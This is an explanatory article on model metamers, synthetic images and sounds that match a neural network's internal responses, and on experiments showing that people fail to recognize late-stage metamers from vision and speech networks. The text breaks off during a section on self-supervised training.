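# Model metamers: testing whether people recognize images and sounds that a neural network treats as the same

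## What a model metamer is and what the test can show

A model metamer is a synthetic image or sound that produces nearly the same response inside an artificial neural network as a natural one does, even though the two may differ greatly as physical signals. Researchers use model metamers to test whether a network ignores the same differences that people ignore. They take a natural stimulus, such as a photograph of a bear, compute a second image that produces nearly the same response in the network, and ask people what the second image shows. If people answer "bear", their answer is consistent with the network's response in this case. If they see only noise, the network has discarded information that people need to recognize the bear.

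A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the test. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) generated metamers for image and speech networks and measured whether people could recognize them. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended the test to more than forty networks. In both studies, people recognized metamers from early stages of a network's processing but mostly failed to recognize those from late stages. This matters to neuroscientists because such networks are currently their leading models of human vision and hearing. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method outside vision and hearing, to networks that process graphs.

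### Metamers in color and in peripheral vision

The idea of metamers comes from the study of color and is much older than neural networks. Fully describing the light that reaches the eye takes a long list of numbers, giving its power at each visible wavelength from about 400 to 700 nanometers. The eye reduces that list to three numbers because daytime color vision depends mainly on three classes of light-sensitive cell, the long-, middle- and short-wavelength cones. In *Colorimetry*, Brainard and Stockman describe each cone as effectively a photon counter. Wavelength affects how likely a cone is to absorb a photon, but every absorbed photon has the same effect. A single cone can therefore respond identically to a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well and a brighter light at a wavelength it absorbs badly.

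The response of a cone class with sensitivity s to a light with spectrum E depends only on the sum of s(λ) × E(λ) over all wavelengths λ. Two lights that give the same three sums, one for each cone class, look the same to the observer, however much their spectra differ. Lights that look the same but have different spectra are called metamers.

In the classic experiment, an observer sees a small disk split down the middle. One half shows a test light, and the other shows a mixture of three fixed lights (red, green and blue) whose intensities the observer adjusts until the halves match. Three lights are enough to match any test light, though sometimes one of them has to be moved to the test side. From this behavioral evidence alone, vision scientists concluded that the eye must reduce light to three quantities and discard the rest, about a century before anyone confirmed the mechanism in the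 cones.

Later researchers applied the same reasoning to later stages of the visual pathway. People have trouble identifying an object away from the center of gaze when other objects are close to it, an effect called crowding. Reduced acuity does not explain the effect. According to *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding*, the loss of acuity is modest, and if this were the only limit, a reader could take in a whole page of 12-point text without moving their eyes. *Beyond Bouma's window* describes an explanation proposed by Balas and colleagues, that peripheral vision may keep only summary statistics of the image, measured within overlapping patches. These statistics came from work on visual texture, where they capture much of what makes two patches of the same gravel look alike.

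If that is right, people should be good at telling different kinds of texture apart and bad at telling apart two samples of the same kind. Ziemba and Simoncelli (2021), in *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision*, found that enlarging the stimulus made observers better at distinguishing different kinds of texture and worse at distinguishing samples of the same kind.

In 2011 Freeman and Simoncelli built a model of this sort that covered the whole visual field, and used it to generate images. The model averages texture-like statistics over regions whose width grows in proportion to their distance from the point of gaze. The ratio of width to distance is called the scale factor, so at a scale factor of 0.5, a region ten degrees from the point of gaze is five degrees wide. Averaging over larger regions discards more of the image, so they looked for the largest scale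 factor at which people still could not tell the images apart, called the critical scale. They put it at about 0.5. Receptive fields (the patch of the visual field to which a single neuron responds) grow at close to this rate in V2, the second visual area of the cortex, so a behavioral experiment seemed to have located a loss of information there.

Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, objected that observers in this experiment had compared synthetic images only with one another, never with the original photographs. Two samples of white noise with the same brightness and contrast as a photograph are hard to tell apart, but nobody would confuse either with the photograph. Wallis and colleagues therefore showed observers three images in succession, two of them identical, and asked which was different. Some trials included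 the original photograph. At a scale factor of 0.5, observers easily told the original from the synthetic image. The estimated critical scale was 0.36 for pictures dominated by textures such as grass, gravel and fur, and 0.22 for pictures with more structure, such as faces, buildings and text.

A model with fixed averaging regions has to work for every image, so the image with the smallest critical scale limits how large the regions can be. Wallis and colleagues therefore concluded that the regions must be at least as small as receptive fields in V1, the first visual area, and the link to V2 no longer holds for the appearance of natural scenes. The experiment had only eight observers, two of them authors, and 0.22 is slightly below 0.25, the smallest scale factor at which the group could generate images. The main finding hardly depends on the exact figure, though, since every observer performed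 well above chance at a scale factor of 0.5.

The dispute is relevant to neural network metamers because showing that synthetic stimuli look alike to people proves little without also comparing them with the natural stimulus. The MIT test makes this comparison by scoring people's answers against the class of the natural original, so two noise-like metamers can look exactly alike and both still fail.

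### Stages, activations and invariance

The networks process an input in stages. An image enters as a list of numbers, such as the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. The first stage turns this list into a new one. Each number in the new list is the output of one unit, which typically computes a weighted sum of some of the incoming numbers and then applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative results with zero. A stage's outputs for a given input are called its activations, and they become the input to the next stage. The last stage produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision. Training adjusts the weights until most decisions are correct.

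An invariance is a change in the input that leaves a system's response unchanged. Recognition depends on invariances. For example, a network should identify a dog whatever the color of its fur, and a word whatever the pitch of the speaker's voice (both examples are from the MIT McGovern Institute's account of the work, *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*). Neuroscientists have long supposed that sensory systems build up such invariances step by step, and it was reasonable to hope that networks trained on recognition would learn the same ones.

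Training does not guarantee that a network will have the same invariances as people. Feather and colleagues note that current networks have so many adjustable weights that training picks out one of many functions that fit the training data. Those functions can agree on ordinary photographs but differ on images that no camera would produce. Two networks may therefore give the same answers on a standard set of test photographs but have quite different invariances.

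In a feedforward network, each stage receives input only from the stage before, so invariances persist and accumulate. Suppose a stage averages neighboring pairs of pixels. The pairs (2, 8) and (5, 5) both become 5. Later stages receive only the 5, so they cannot recover which pair was in the image. In general, let f(x) be the activations of some stage for input x, and let g be everything the network does afterwards. If f(x) = f(y), then g(f(x)) = g(f(y)). Two inputs that produce the same activations at one stage therefore produce the same activations at all later stages, and the network's final decision is the same for both.

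A metamer that matches its reference at a late stage, however, generally produces different activations at earlier stages, just as the pairs (2, 8) and (5, 5) have the same average but differ before averaging. The set of metamers can therefore only stay the same or grow from one stage to the next. Some networks contain shortcuts that carry information around a stage, so a match at that stage would not guarantee a match at later ones. For these networks, Feather and colleagues generated metamers only at points where all the branches rejoin.

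In practice, metamers match closely but never perfectly, so the equations hold only approximately and the experimenters have to check how good each match is.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

Adversarial perturbations reveal a better-known mismatch in the opposite direction, where people have an invariance that the network lacks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter a network's decision, that people barely notice or don't notice at all.

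Researchers define a "small" perturbation by choosing a measure of size and a limit, written ε (epsilon). Let d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on be the changes to the numbers that make up the image. The L2 norm of the perturbation is √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …), the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the size of the largest single change. A perturbation is admissible if its norm is at most ε.

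The limits Feather and colleagues used for images included ε = 3 under the L2 norm, and ε = 4/255 and 8/255 under the L∞ norm, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ limit of 4/255 allows every value in the picture to change by up to four steps. An L2 limit of 3 instead caps the overall change across the image. It would allow nine values to change from 0 to 1, since √9 = 3. If the change is spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values, each value can change by about 0.008, or about two steps in 255.

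### Four sets of stimuli

Feather and colleagues set out the logic of their test in terms of four sets, all defined relative to one natural stimulus, the reference.

| Set | What belongs to it when the reference is a photograph of a bear |
|---|---|
| Human class | Every image that people classify as a bear |
| Human metamers | Every image that people cannot tell apart from this photograph |
| Model class | Every image that the network classifies as a bear |
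| Model metamers | Every image that produces the same activations as this photograph at a chosen stage |

People who cannot tell an image from the photograph will also give it the same name, so human metamers lie inside the human class. Model metamers lie inside the model class, by the argument about feedforward networks above. A network without a classifier has no model class, but the test still applies because the network has metamers at every stage.

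Experiments are needed to find out how the human sets and the model sets overlap. If a network replicates the human system, all its metamers for a picture of a bear, from every stage, should fall inside the set of images that people call a bear. Researchers use the metamer test to look for metamers that fall outside that set.

Resistance to adversarial perturbations concerns the other two sets, the human metamers and the model class. An adversarial example is an image that people cannot distinguish from the reference but that the network puts in a different class. A fully resistant network's model class would contain all the human metamers. Neither resistance nor having metamers that people recognize implies the other. For example, a network could label every image "bear" because its last stage produces the same activations for every input. No perturbation could change its output, so it would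 be perfectly resistant. But every image would be a metamer of the bear photograph at that stage, and people would recognize almost none of them as bears.

Experimenters can read out every activation in a network and compute new model metamers at will. They don't have that kind of access to a human brain, so they can't generate human metamers in the same way. They therefore have to compare the two through behavior, by generating stimuli from the network and asking people about them.

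### Why the test asks people to recognize, not to discriminate

In the color experiments and the work on peripheral vision, observers judged whether two stimuli looked the same. The MIT group uses a more lenient test, in which people name what they see or hear.

Feather and colleagues consider the classical test of indistinguishability too sensitive because most of the networks learn only a single task. A person comparing two stimuli can use any difference that registers anywhere in the sensory system, including differences irrelevant to that task. Suppose a network trained to identify spoken words handles words exactly as people do. It could properly respond in the same way to a word spoken by a woman and the same word spoken by a man. The two recordings would be metamers for the network, but any listener would hear the difference at once. The network would therefore fail the test even though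 it had made no mistake about words.

The same network passes a recognition test, because listeners report the same word both times. The recognition test is more lenient, but a network that fails it would also fail the stricter test of whether people can tell the metamer from the original. If people cannot recognize a metamer as a bear, they can certainly tell it apart from a clear photograph of a bear.

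A metamer can pass the test in two ways. It may look or sound like the original, as usually happens at early stages, where the network has discarded little information. Or it may be plainly different but still recognizable as the same kind of thing. The second outcome is more interesting because it means the network has discarded a lot of information that people don't need to recognize what kind of thing it is. Recognition scores alone don't distinguish the two cases, so Feather and colleagues suggest combining their test with a traditional same-or-different test.

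### What follows from failing and from passing

A metamer and its reference produce the same activations at a given stage of a network. If that stage captured everything that people's judgments on a recognition task depend on, people would have no basis for classifying the two differently, and whoever recognized the reference would recognize the metamer. If people reliably recognize references and reliably fail to recognize their metamers, the stage does not capture everything those judgments depend on. In their 2019 paper, Feather and colleagues therefore call recognizability "a necessary condition" for a network's representations to replicate those of humans.

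A network that fails this test is therefore not a full account of the human recognition behavior that the experiment measured. A metamer from one stage is also a metamer for all later stages, so if people cannot recognize metamers from a middle stage, that is evidence against every later stage too. The earliest stage at which recognition breaks down gives some indication of where the problem begins, which tests that use only the network's final decision cannot show.

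Passing the test establishes far less. Feather and colleagues give the example of a model that merely copies its input. Its only metamer of a photograph is the photograph itself, which people recognize easily, so the model gets a perfect score without recognizing anything. The same is true of any transformation that loses no information, such as shuffling the pixels into a fixed new order. The test detects invariances that a model has and people lack, not the reverse, so a model with no invariances passes. A good score is meaningful only for a network that demonstrably performs the recognition task, and even then the network may lack human invariances that other tests, such as adversarial perturbations or added noise, would expose.

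Failure also does not show that the brain lacks the features the network computes. For a model of the eye that contained only the long-wavelength cone, many pairs of lights that look different to people would be metamers, so the model would fail a color-naming test badly. Yet people do have long-wavelength cones, and the model describes them correctly; it only leaves out the other two classes. Feather and colleagues report a similar case in hearing. There is considerable evidence that human hearing uses statistics of sound averaged over time, much as peripheral vision may use statistics averaged over space. Yet listeners cannot recognize speech metamers that match only such statistics, because the averages do not carry enough information to identify a word.

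## How a metamer is generated and checked

To generate a metamer, researchers search for an input that meets a condition for each unit at the chosen stage. An observer in the color-matching experiment could do this by hand because there were only three lights to adjust and three quantities to match. But a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and a stage of a network can have many thousands of activations. Nobody could find a match by trial and error, so researchers use a computer to search, with the same calculus used to train networks.

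The search is older than the metamer test. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) looked for images whose activations were close to those of a given photograph. Feather and colleagues added explicit rules for deciding whether a search had succeeded, then tested whether people recognized the results.

### The search

The 2023 procedure starts with the reference, for example the photograph of a bear. The program passes it through the network and records every activation at the chosen stage. This list is A. If the stage applies the same set of filters at many positions in the image, as most stages of image networks do, A contains the output of every filter at every position. The program then creates a second image out of random noise, passes it through the same network and records its activations, A′. The mismatch between the two is

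‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars stand for the L2 norm, so the top of the fraction is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Dividing by ‖A‖ measures that distance relative to the size of the reference's activations. This matters because activations can be much larger at one stage than at another, so a distance of 5 could be small at the first and large at the second. The mismatch is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if every unit outputs zero for the second image. Mahendran and Vedaldi normalized their error in the same way so that it would lie between 0 and 1 near the solution.

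(Feather and colleagues describe their measure as a squared error, but the formula they print has no square. Squaring would not change which images have the smallest mismatch, or the direction in which the search moves at any point.)

Next, the program computes the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the image. The gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each number in the image, giving how fast the mismatch would change if that number increased slightly. The program reduces the mismatch by moving every number in the image a little way against its gradient, then computes new activations and a new gradient and repeats. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Here only the image changes, so the search does not alter the network being tested.

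Any fixed preprocessing of the image counts as part of the network. Image networks typically subtract an average from each color channel and divide the result by a standard deviation before the first stage, and the gradient passes back through these operations too.

For images, each starting value comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the starting image is medium gray with faint colored speckle. For sounds, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 10⁻⁷, which is close to silence. Feather and colleagues chose noise because it does not favor any class of object. A search that began from a photograph of a dog might end with something dog-like for reasons unrelated to the network. They also left out the smoothness penalties that many researchers use to make such images look more natural, because the penalties would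 hide the differences the test is meant to detect.

The search runs for 24,000 steps. The L2 norm of each step is limited to 1 at first, and the limit halves after every 3,000 steps, ending at 1/128. A step of norm 1, spread evenly over the whole image, changes each value by about 0.0026, which is less than the gap of 1/255 between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Shrinking the steps lets the search settle closer to the best point in its path. The group adapted a code library called robustness, whose documentation page *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* gives a very similar recipe for recovering an image from its activations, with the same kind of gray starting image and the same normalized mismatch. The library rescales each gradient to a fixed length before taking the step. Once such a search is less than half a step from the best point in its path, the next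 full step carries it past that point and leaves it farther away than before.

None of these settings is essential to the method. In 2019, Feather and colleagues also started from noise and followed the gradient, but they ran 15,000 iterations of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each number separately, based on recent gradients. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026), Ono, Yamashita and colleagues also used Adam, with the same mean and spread of starting noise, but stopped after 800 iterations.

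They had fewer values to match, however. Their models use a network's activations to predict the responses of two areas of the human visual cortex. Each model gave at most 1,350 predicted responses, although a single image had to match those of up to fifteen related models at once. The remaining mismatch was typically about 1 percent of the size of the reference's predicted response. The number of steps a search needs evidently depends heavily on what it has to match.

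The full search takes between 5 minutes and 2 hours for one image or sound, depending on the network and the stage, according to *model_metamers_pytorch*, the code repository for the paper by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023). They used 400 reference images, so a network with eight stages requires 3,200 metamers, or about 270 to 6,400 hours of computing.

### Units that output zero

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a unit's negative results with zero, makes the search harder. Suppose a unit outputs 3 for the reference, but its weighted sum for the noise image is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If a small change to the image raises the sum to −1.9, the output is still 0 and the mismatch is no smaller. The gradient through this unit is therefore zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the next step even though its output is far from the target of 3.

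Feather and colleagues found that noise images left many units in this state, which made stages ending in a ReLU hard to match. Their solution, which they had already used in 2019, changes only how the gradient is calculated. At the stage being matched, the program treats the slope of the ReLU as 1 everywhere, including below zero. The gradient can then move the sum of the unit in the example from −2 toward 0 and on toward 3. A unit that correctly outputs zero has no error, so it adds nothing to the gradient. ReLUs at earlier stages keep their ordinary gradient.

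With this change, the program no longer follows the true gradient of the mismatch, so a search could fail. The change cannot make a bad match look good, because the program still computes the activations with the ordinary ReLU, and the experimenters use those activations to judge the finished metamer.

### Networks with shortcuts

Networks with residual connections need a different precaution. These connections are shortcuts that add a stage's input to its output. ResNet50, which Feather and colleagues used in many of their experiments, is built from blocks that contain them.

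If a stage replaces both numbers in a pair with their average, the inputs (2, 8) and (5, 5) both give (5, 5), so they are metamers at that stage. But if a shortcut adds the stage's input to its output, the next stage receives (2, 8) + (5, 5) = (7, 13) for the first input and (5, 5) + (5, 5) = (10, 10) for the second. The shortcut restores the difference that the averaging removed. We would therefore learn nothing about the network's decision from a person's failure to recognize such a metamer, because the network as a whole still has the information missing from the stage's output.

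After the addition there is no other route forward, which is why the group matched activations only there.

### Deciding whether a match is good enough

Gradient descent gets close to a match but never reaches it exactly, and it can get stuck at an image where the mismatch is still large but no small change reduces it. Feather and colleagues therefore ran two tests on every metamer before using it in an experiment.

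The first test compares the activations of the metamer with those of the reference at the chosen stage, using three measures. One is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀ ( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² )

Here x stands for the activations for the reference and y for the corresponding activations for the metamer. The ratio is large when the differences are small compared with the activations, and every extra 10 dB makes the ratio ten times larger. The formula expresses the mismatch from the search in decibels, since SNR = −20 log₁₀(‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖). A mismatch of 0.1 corresponds to 20 dB, and one of 0.01 to 40 dB.

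The other two measures are correlations. Pearson's R² is the square of the ordinary correlation and shows how closely the two lists follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between their rank orders. Each measure can miss an error that another detects. If every activation for the metamer were twice what it should be, both correlations would be perfect, but the signal-to-noise ratio would be 0 dB. If a handful of units had enormous activations and matched well, the signal-to-noise ratio could be high while thousands of weaker units were wrong. Spearman's ρ would show this, because it gives large activations no extra weight.

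The threshold for a good score depends on the network and the stage. Two unrelated photographs can produce correlated activations because some units are usually more active than others, so a fixed threshold might accept matches that are no better than chance. The experimenters instead drew 1,000,000 random pairs of images or sounds from the training data and computed the same three scores for each pair to form a null distribution. They discarded any metamer that did not fall outside this distribution on all three measures. The only exception was HMAX, an older vision model designed largely by hand, for which they used only the signal-to-noise ratio.

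A metamer passes the second test if the network classifies it the same way as the reference. For images, the network had to put both in the same one of the 16 broad categories that people chose from in the experiments, such as bear, car and clock. The networks distinguish 1,000 narrower classes, 231 of which fall within the 16 categories, so a metamer could pass even if the network classified it as a different kind of bear from the reference. For speech, the network had to give both sounds the same label out of 794, one of which meant that no word was present. Some models had no classifier, so the experimenters trained a simple one on top. Very few metamers that passed the first test failed the second.

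The first test alone is fairly easy to pass, because a score can be better than a million random pairs and still be some way from a perfect match. The matches were much better than the rule required, with correlations typically close to 1. The 2019 experiments used less strict rules, requiring only the same label and a Spearman correlation outside the null distribution. In those experiments, the final stage was among the easiest to match, with a median Spearman correlation above 0.99.

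The second test also means that an approximate match is enough to show a disagreement between people and the network. The network classifies the metamer as a bear despite the small remaining differences between its activations and the reference's. If people can't recognize it as a bear, they and the network disagree about that image, even if those differences are the reason and people would recognize a perfect metamer.

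### A worked example with three numbers

The whole procedure can be done by hand on a small example. Suppose the input is three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the stage computes two activations, x₁ + x₂ and x₃. For a given x₃, any values of x₁ and x₂ with the same sum produce the same activations.

The reference is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), so A = (1.0, 0.5). The search starts from (0.3, 0.3, 0.9), which stands in for the noise and produces A′ = (0.6, 0.9). The first activation is 0.4 too low and the second is 0.4 too high.

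To keep the arithmetic simple, the search minimizes half the squared error, ½‖A′ − A‖², and each step subtracts 0.5 times the gradient from the input. The gradient for each input number is then the error in the activation it feeds. It is −0.4 for x₁ and x₂, which both feed the sum, and +0.4 for x₃. The first step therefore adds 0.2 to x₁ and x₂ and subtracts 0.2 from x₃, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.7). The sum is now correct, but x₃ is still 0.2 too high, so the second step changes only x₃.

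| | Input | Activations | Mismatch | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.5) | | |
| Start | (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.506 | 5.9 dB |
| After step 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.179 | 14.9 dB |
| After step 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.089 | 21.0 dB |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.5) | 0 | infinite |

Each later step halves the remaining error, which adds about 6 dB to the ratio. After ten steps the ratio is about 69 dB, but the error never reaches zero.

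The search converges on (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a metamer of the reference (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). The metamer matches the reference in what the stage responds to and keeps the rest from the starting input. For example, the difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.6 in the reference, but it stays at its starting value of 0 throughout the search. Each step changes x₁ and x₂ by the same amount because the error depends on them only through their sum. A search from (0.5, 0.1, 0.9) would have ended at (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), keeping its starting difference of 0.4.

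### Why noise survives

The same thing happens in any stage that computes only weighted sums. If the weights form a matrix W, the activations are Wx, and the gradient of half the squared error is Wᵀ(Wx − A), which is a combination of the rows of W. If changing the input by v leaves the activations unchanged, then Wv = 0, so v is at right angles to every row and no step can have a component along v. In the example, the rows are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and v is (1, −1, 0).

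Real networks are not linear, and the changes that leave the activations the same differ from one image to another. Over thousands of steps, the search may therefore alter parts of the starting noise that a linear stage would have preserved exactly. But much of the noise can still remain. The last stage of these image networks produces 1,000 scores from 150,528 input values, so at any given image there are at least 149,528 independent directions in which a small change has, to a first approximation, no effect on the scores. The gradient does not move the search in any of these directions.

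The effect is easy to see in the tutorial for plenoptic, an open-source Python library for generating stimuli from models. In the first example, the model only blurs an image, and the reference is a photograph of Albert Einstein. A search that starts from white noise ends with a blurry Einstein covered in static. A clean, blurry Einstein would also be a metamer, as would the same picture with any fine detail added, because blurring removes that detail. When the search starts from a photograph of Marie Curie, the fine detail of that photograph remains as a faint shadow over Einstein. The model's output is practically the same in every case.

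The static that remains from the starting image is evidence that the model is invariant to fine detail. If the model had responded to fine detail, the static would have increased the mismatch and the search would have removed it. People do not share this invariance, since anyone looking at the picture notices the static at once. The starting image determines how visible the invariance is. The tutorial also starts a search from pink noise, which contains much less fine detail than white noise, and the result looks like an ordinary blurred photograph that barely shows the invariance, although the model still has it.

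### What the procedure does not guarantee

A metamer does not produce exactly the same activations in the network as the original image or sound. If the network classifies its inputs, checking that it gives both the same label largely makes up for this. The check is weaker for a model that does not classify its inputs, because the label comes from a classifier that the experimenters added. Ono and colleagues note a similar limitation of their own images, whose low average error did not ensure an exact match for every model in a group.

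Each search also finds only one metamer out of a network's enormous set, and some kinds may turn up far more often than others. Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers*, show how misleading the sample can be, using a simple model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The model responds to medium-sized detail but not to very fine detail, very gradual changes in brightness or the overall brightness level.

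The standard search can miss some of a model's metamers, so similar-looking results don't show that all of them look alike. Broderick and colleagues ran this search twice, from different patches of white noise, and got two pictures of Einstein that looked the same. They then generated metamers in pairs, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between the two. One pair differed visibly in the brightness of Einstein's face. In another, a strong diagonal pattern of light and dark ran across one of the pictures. These metamers matched the reference about as well as the first two.

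Feather and colleagues point out that uneven sampling cannot explain a failure of the metamer test, because every unrecognizable metamer the search finds counts against the network, however unusual it is within the set. They accept that sampling could affect comparisons between networks. If the search ends at recognizable metamers more often for one network than for another, the first will score better even if both have the same invariances. They know of no reason to think this happens, but also of no obvious way to rule it out.

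The recognition scores in the experiments therefore describe only the metamers that this particular search finds. A score of zero would not mean that a network has no recognizable metamers, because the reference image or sound always matches its own activations perfectly. If the score is high, a different search, such as one that starts elsewhere or uses no gradients, might still find metamers that nobody can recognize.

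## Human recognition of metamers from standard image networks

If a metamer passes both checks, the network puts it in the same category as the reference. The experimenters still have to test whether people do too. Feather and colleagues looked through examples before every full experiment and found that the largest effects were obvious. But natural images vary so much that the researchers could not be sure how an experiment would turn out, so they measured recognition under controlled conditions.

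### The recognition task

The 400 reference photographs came from the validation set of ImageNet1K, a widely used collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes. The validation images are kept separate from the training images. Each of the 16 categories had 25 photographs. Five categories were animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five were vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six were everyday objects (knife, bottle, oven, chair, clock and keyboard).

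Each trial showed a cross in the center of the screen, then a photograph or a metamer, then pink noise, each for 300 milliseconds. The participant then clicked on one of 16 icons, one for each category, in a four-by-four grid. The noise acts as a mask, cutting short the visual processing that would otherwise continue after the image disappears. This limits people to roughly one glance, which makes for a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass.

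Random guessing would be right once in 16 trials on average, or 6.25 percent of the time. In the group's earlier laboratory experiments, people correctly identified 88.8 percent of natural photographs. The online participants in 2023 did at least about as well, so one glance is evidently enough to recognize a clear photograph.

Because the task is forced choice, low scores overstate how many images people recognized. If people recognize some images and guess at random on the rest, a score of 20 percent means they recognized only about 15 percent. Someone who sees just enough to rule out half the categories will score 12.5 percent without recognizing anything. Feather and colleagues warn that people can beat chance on this task even when images are severely distorted.

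Each participant saw only one version of each of the 400 images, either the photograph or a metamer from one stage of one network. Otherwise, someone who had already seen a photograph of a bear might spot traces of it in a later metamer. The program assigned images to conditions at random and mixed all the conditions. If a metamer had failed the matching checks, the participant saw the photograph instead, and the researchers counted it as a natural-image trial.

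The participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, so the group screened out people who were not paying attention. Everyone completed 16 practice trials with feedback, then a 12-trial demonstration that mixed photographs and metamers. To continue, they needed at least 7 correct answers in the demonstration, the lowest score among 16 people who had seen the same images in the laboratory. The main experiment also included 16 catch trials, which showed one of the category icons, and the group excluded anyone who missed more than one. Of the 417 people who took the demonstration, 341 passed and continued, and 270 remained in the analysis across twelve image experiments.

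Because the demonstration contained metamers, it tended to keep people who were relatively good at recognizing them. Any resulting bias should have raised the scores for metamers.

Each experiment had about 20 participants. The group chose this target after a pilot study with ten people suggested that 18 would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest difference they planned to analyze. That difference was between two methods of adversarial training, and the gap between people and standard networks was far larger.

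### Five networks trained on ImageNet

In the 2019 study, Feather and colleagues tested 16 people on metamers from the networks VGG-19, Inception-V3 and ResNet-101-V2. People generally could not recognize the metamers from the deepest layers, according to *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception*, from the MIT Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

The 2023 study repeated the test with 22 new participants and five networks. *Model metamers illuminate divergences between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, lists each network's rank at the time on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural responses in the visual system.

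| Network | Design | Stages tested | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Five convolutional layers, then three fully connected ones | 8 | 59th |
| VGG-19 | A plain stack of 19 layers with small filters | 9 | 2nd |
| ResNet50 | 50 layers with residual connections | 7 | 11th |
| ResNet101 | 101 layers with residual connections | 7 | 4th |
| CORnet-S | Four blocks named after areas of the visual cortex, with feedback inside blocks | 5 | 1st |

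Recognition followed the same pattern in all five networks. People could recognize metamers from the early stages, which mostly looked like the original photographs. Recognition then fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. While preparing a side experiment on ResNet50, the researchers looked at examples from the first three of its seven stages and judged them so close to the photographs that they expected near-perfect scores. Most of the loss in that network therefore comes in the later stages.

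The networks recognized their own metamers as well as they recognized natural photographs. This follows from how the group selected the metamers, since it had discarded any that the network put in a different category from the reference. The networks' performance is the standard for judging people's scores.

Feather and colleagues compared people with each network by giving the network exactly the metamers that each participant had seen, which produced one network curve per participant. They then tested whether people scored lower than the network overall and whether the gap changed with the stage. They judged significance by shuffling the labels 10,000 times and checking how often the shuffled data gave an equally large effect. Both effects were significant for every network (P < 0.0001).

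The experiment had 37 conditions (36 stages and the natural photographs), so each participant saw only about ten images per condition. One person's score at one stage is therefore unreliable, since a participant who guesses on ten trials has a 48 percent chance of getting at least one right. The average across participants is much steadier, because with about 220 answers per stage, guessing would usually give a score within two percentage points of 6.25 percent, the chance level. The experiment could not rule out that people recognized a few percent of late-stage metamers, but it could easily have detected recognition anywhere near the level for photographs.

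Benchmark rank made no difference to this outcome. Human recognition ended up near chance for metamers from both CORnet-S, which its designers modeled on the visual cortex, and AlexNet, which ranked 58 places lower.

### Networks trained on larger datasets

ImageNet1K contains about 1.3 million training photographs, so the five networks might have failed because they were trained on too few. Larger networks with much more training data became available during the project, and the group tested five of them with 21 new participants.

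These models came from three lines of work. CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match images with their accompanying text rather than to choose from a fixed list of classes. Semi-weakly supervised learning (SWSL) uses around a billion social media images, with their hashtags as rough labels. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and, at every layer, allow the representation of each patch to use information from all the others. Convolutional networks such as VGG-19 instead combine information from neighboring positions first, and only gradually from the whole image.

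Human recognition again fell across the stages, coming close to chance at the latest ones, and differed significantly from the networks' recognition for all five networks. One of the SWSL networks was a ResNet50, which was also used in the first experiment, so training the same architecture on much more data did not remove the difference.

Training on much larger datasets does make networks more human-like in another way, by improving their accuracy on unusual images like silhouettes and line drawings, which ordinary networks handle much worse than people do. Evidently a network can learn to recognize a wider range of images while remaining invariant to changes that make an image unrecognizable to people.

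### Errors without a pattern

Wrong answers can also be informative. If people often mistook metamers of bears for dogs but seldom for airplanes, the metamers would still contain something animal-like, even though the recognition score counts both answers as wrong.

Feather and colleagues tested whether people tended to confuse the same categories. They used confusion matrices, tables that show how often people chose each category for images from each category. They randomly split the participants into halves 1,000 times, each time building a matrix from each half and calculating the correlation between the two. If people shared a tendency to confuse particular categories, the correlation should be higher than when the answers are shuffled. They found no reliable pattern for late stages.

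That fits the impression that late-stage metamers look like noise, but it is weaker evidence than the recognition scores. A confusion matrix for 16 categories has 256 cells, and a single stage in the first experiment yielded only about 220 answers, or 110 in each half. A strong tendency to confuse bears with dogs should have shown up, but a slight one could have gone unnoticed.

### Training without labels

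All five networks in the first experiment were trained on over a million labeled photographs. Children don't learn to see this way, so the labels were an obvious possible cause of people's failure to recognize the metamers. A network trained only to produce the right label doesn't have to preserve anything about the image that the label doesn't depend on.

Self-supervised training uses no labels. The program makes two altered versions of the same photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and adjusts the network so that both produce similar outputs. Some methods also make the outputs for different photographs less similar.

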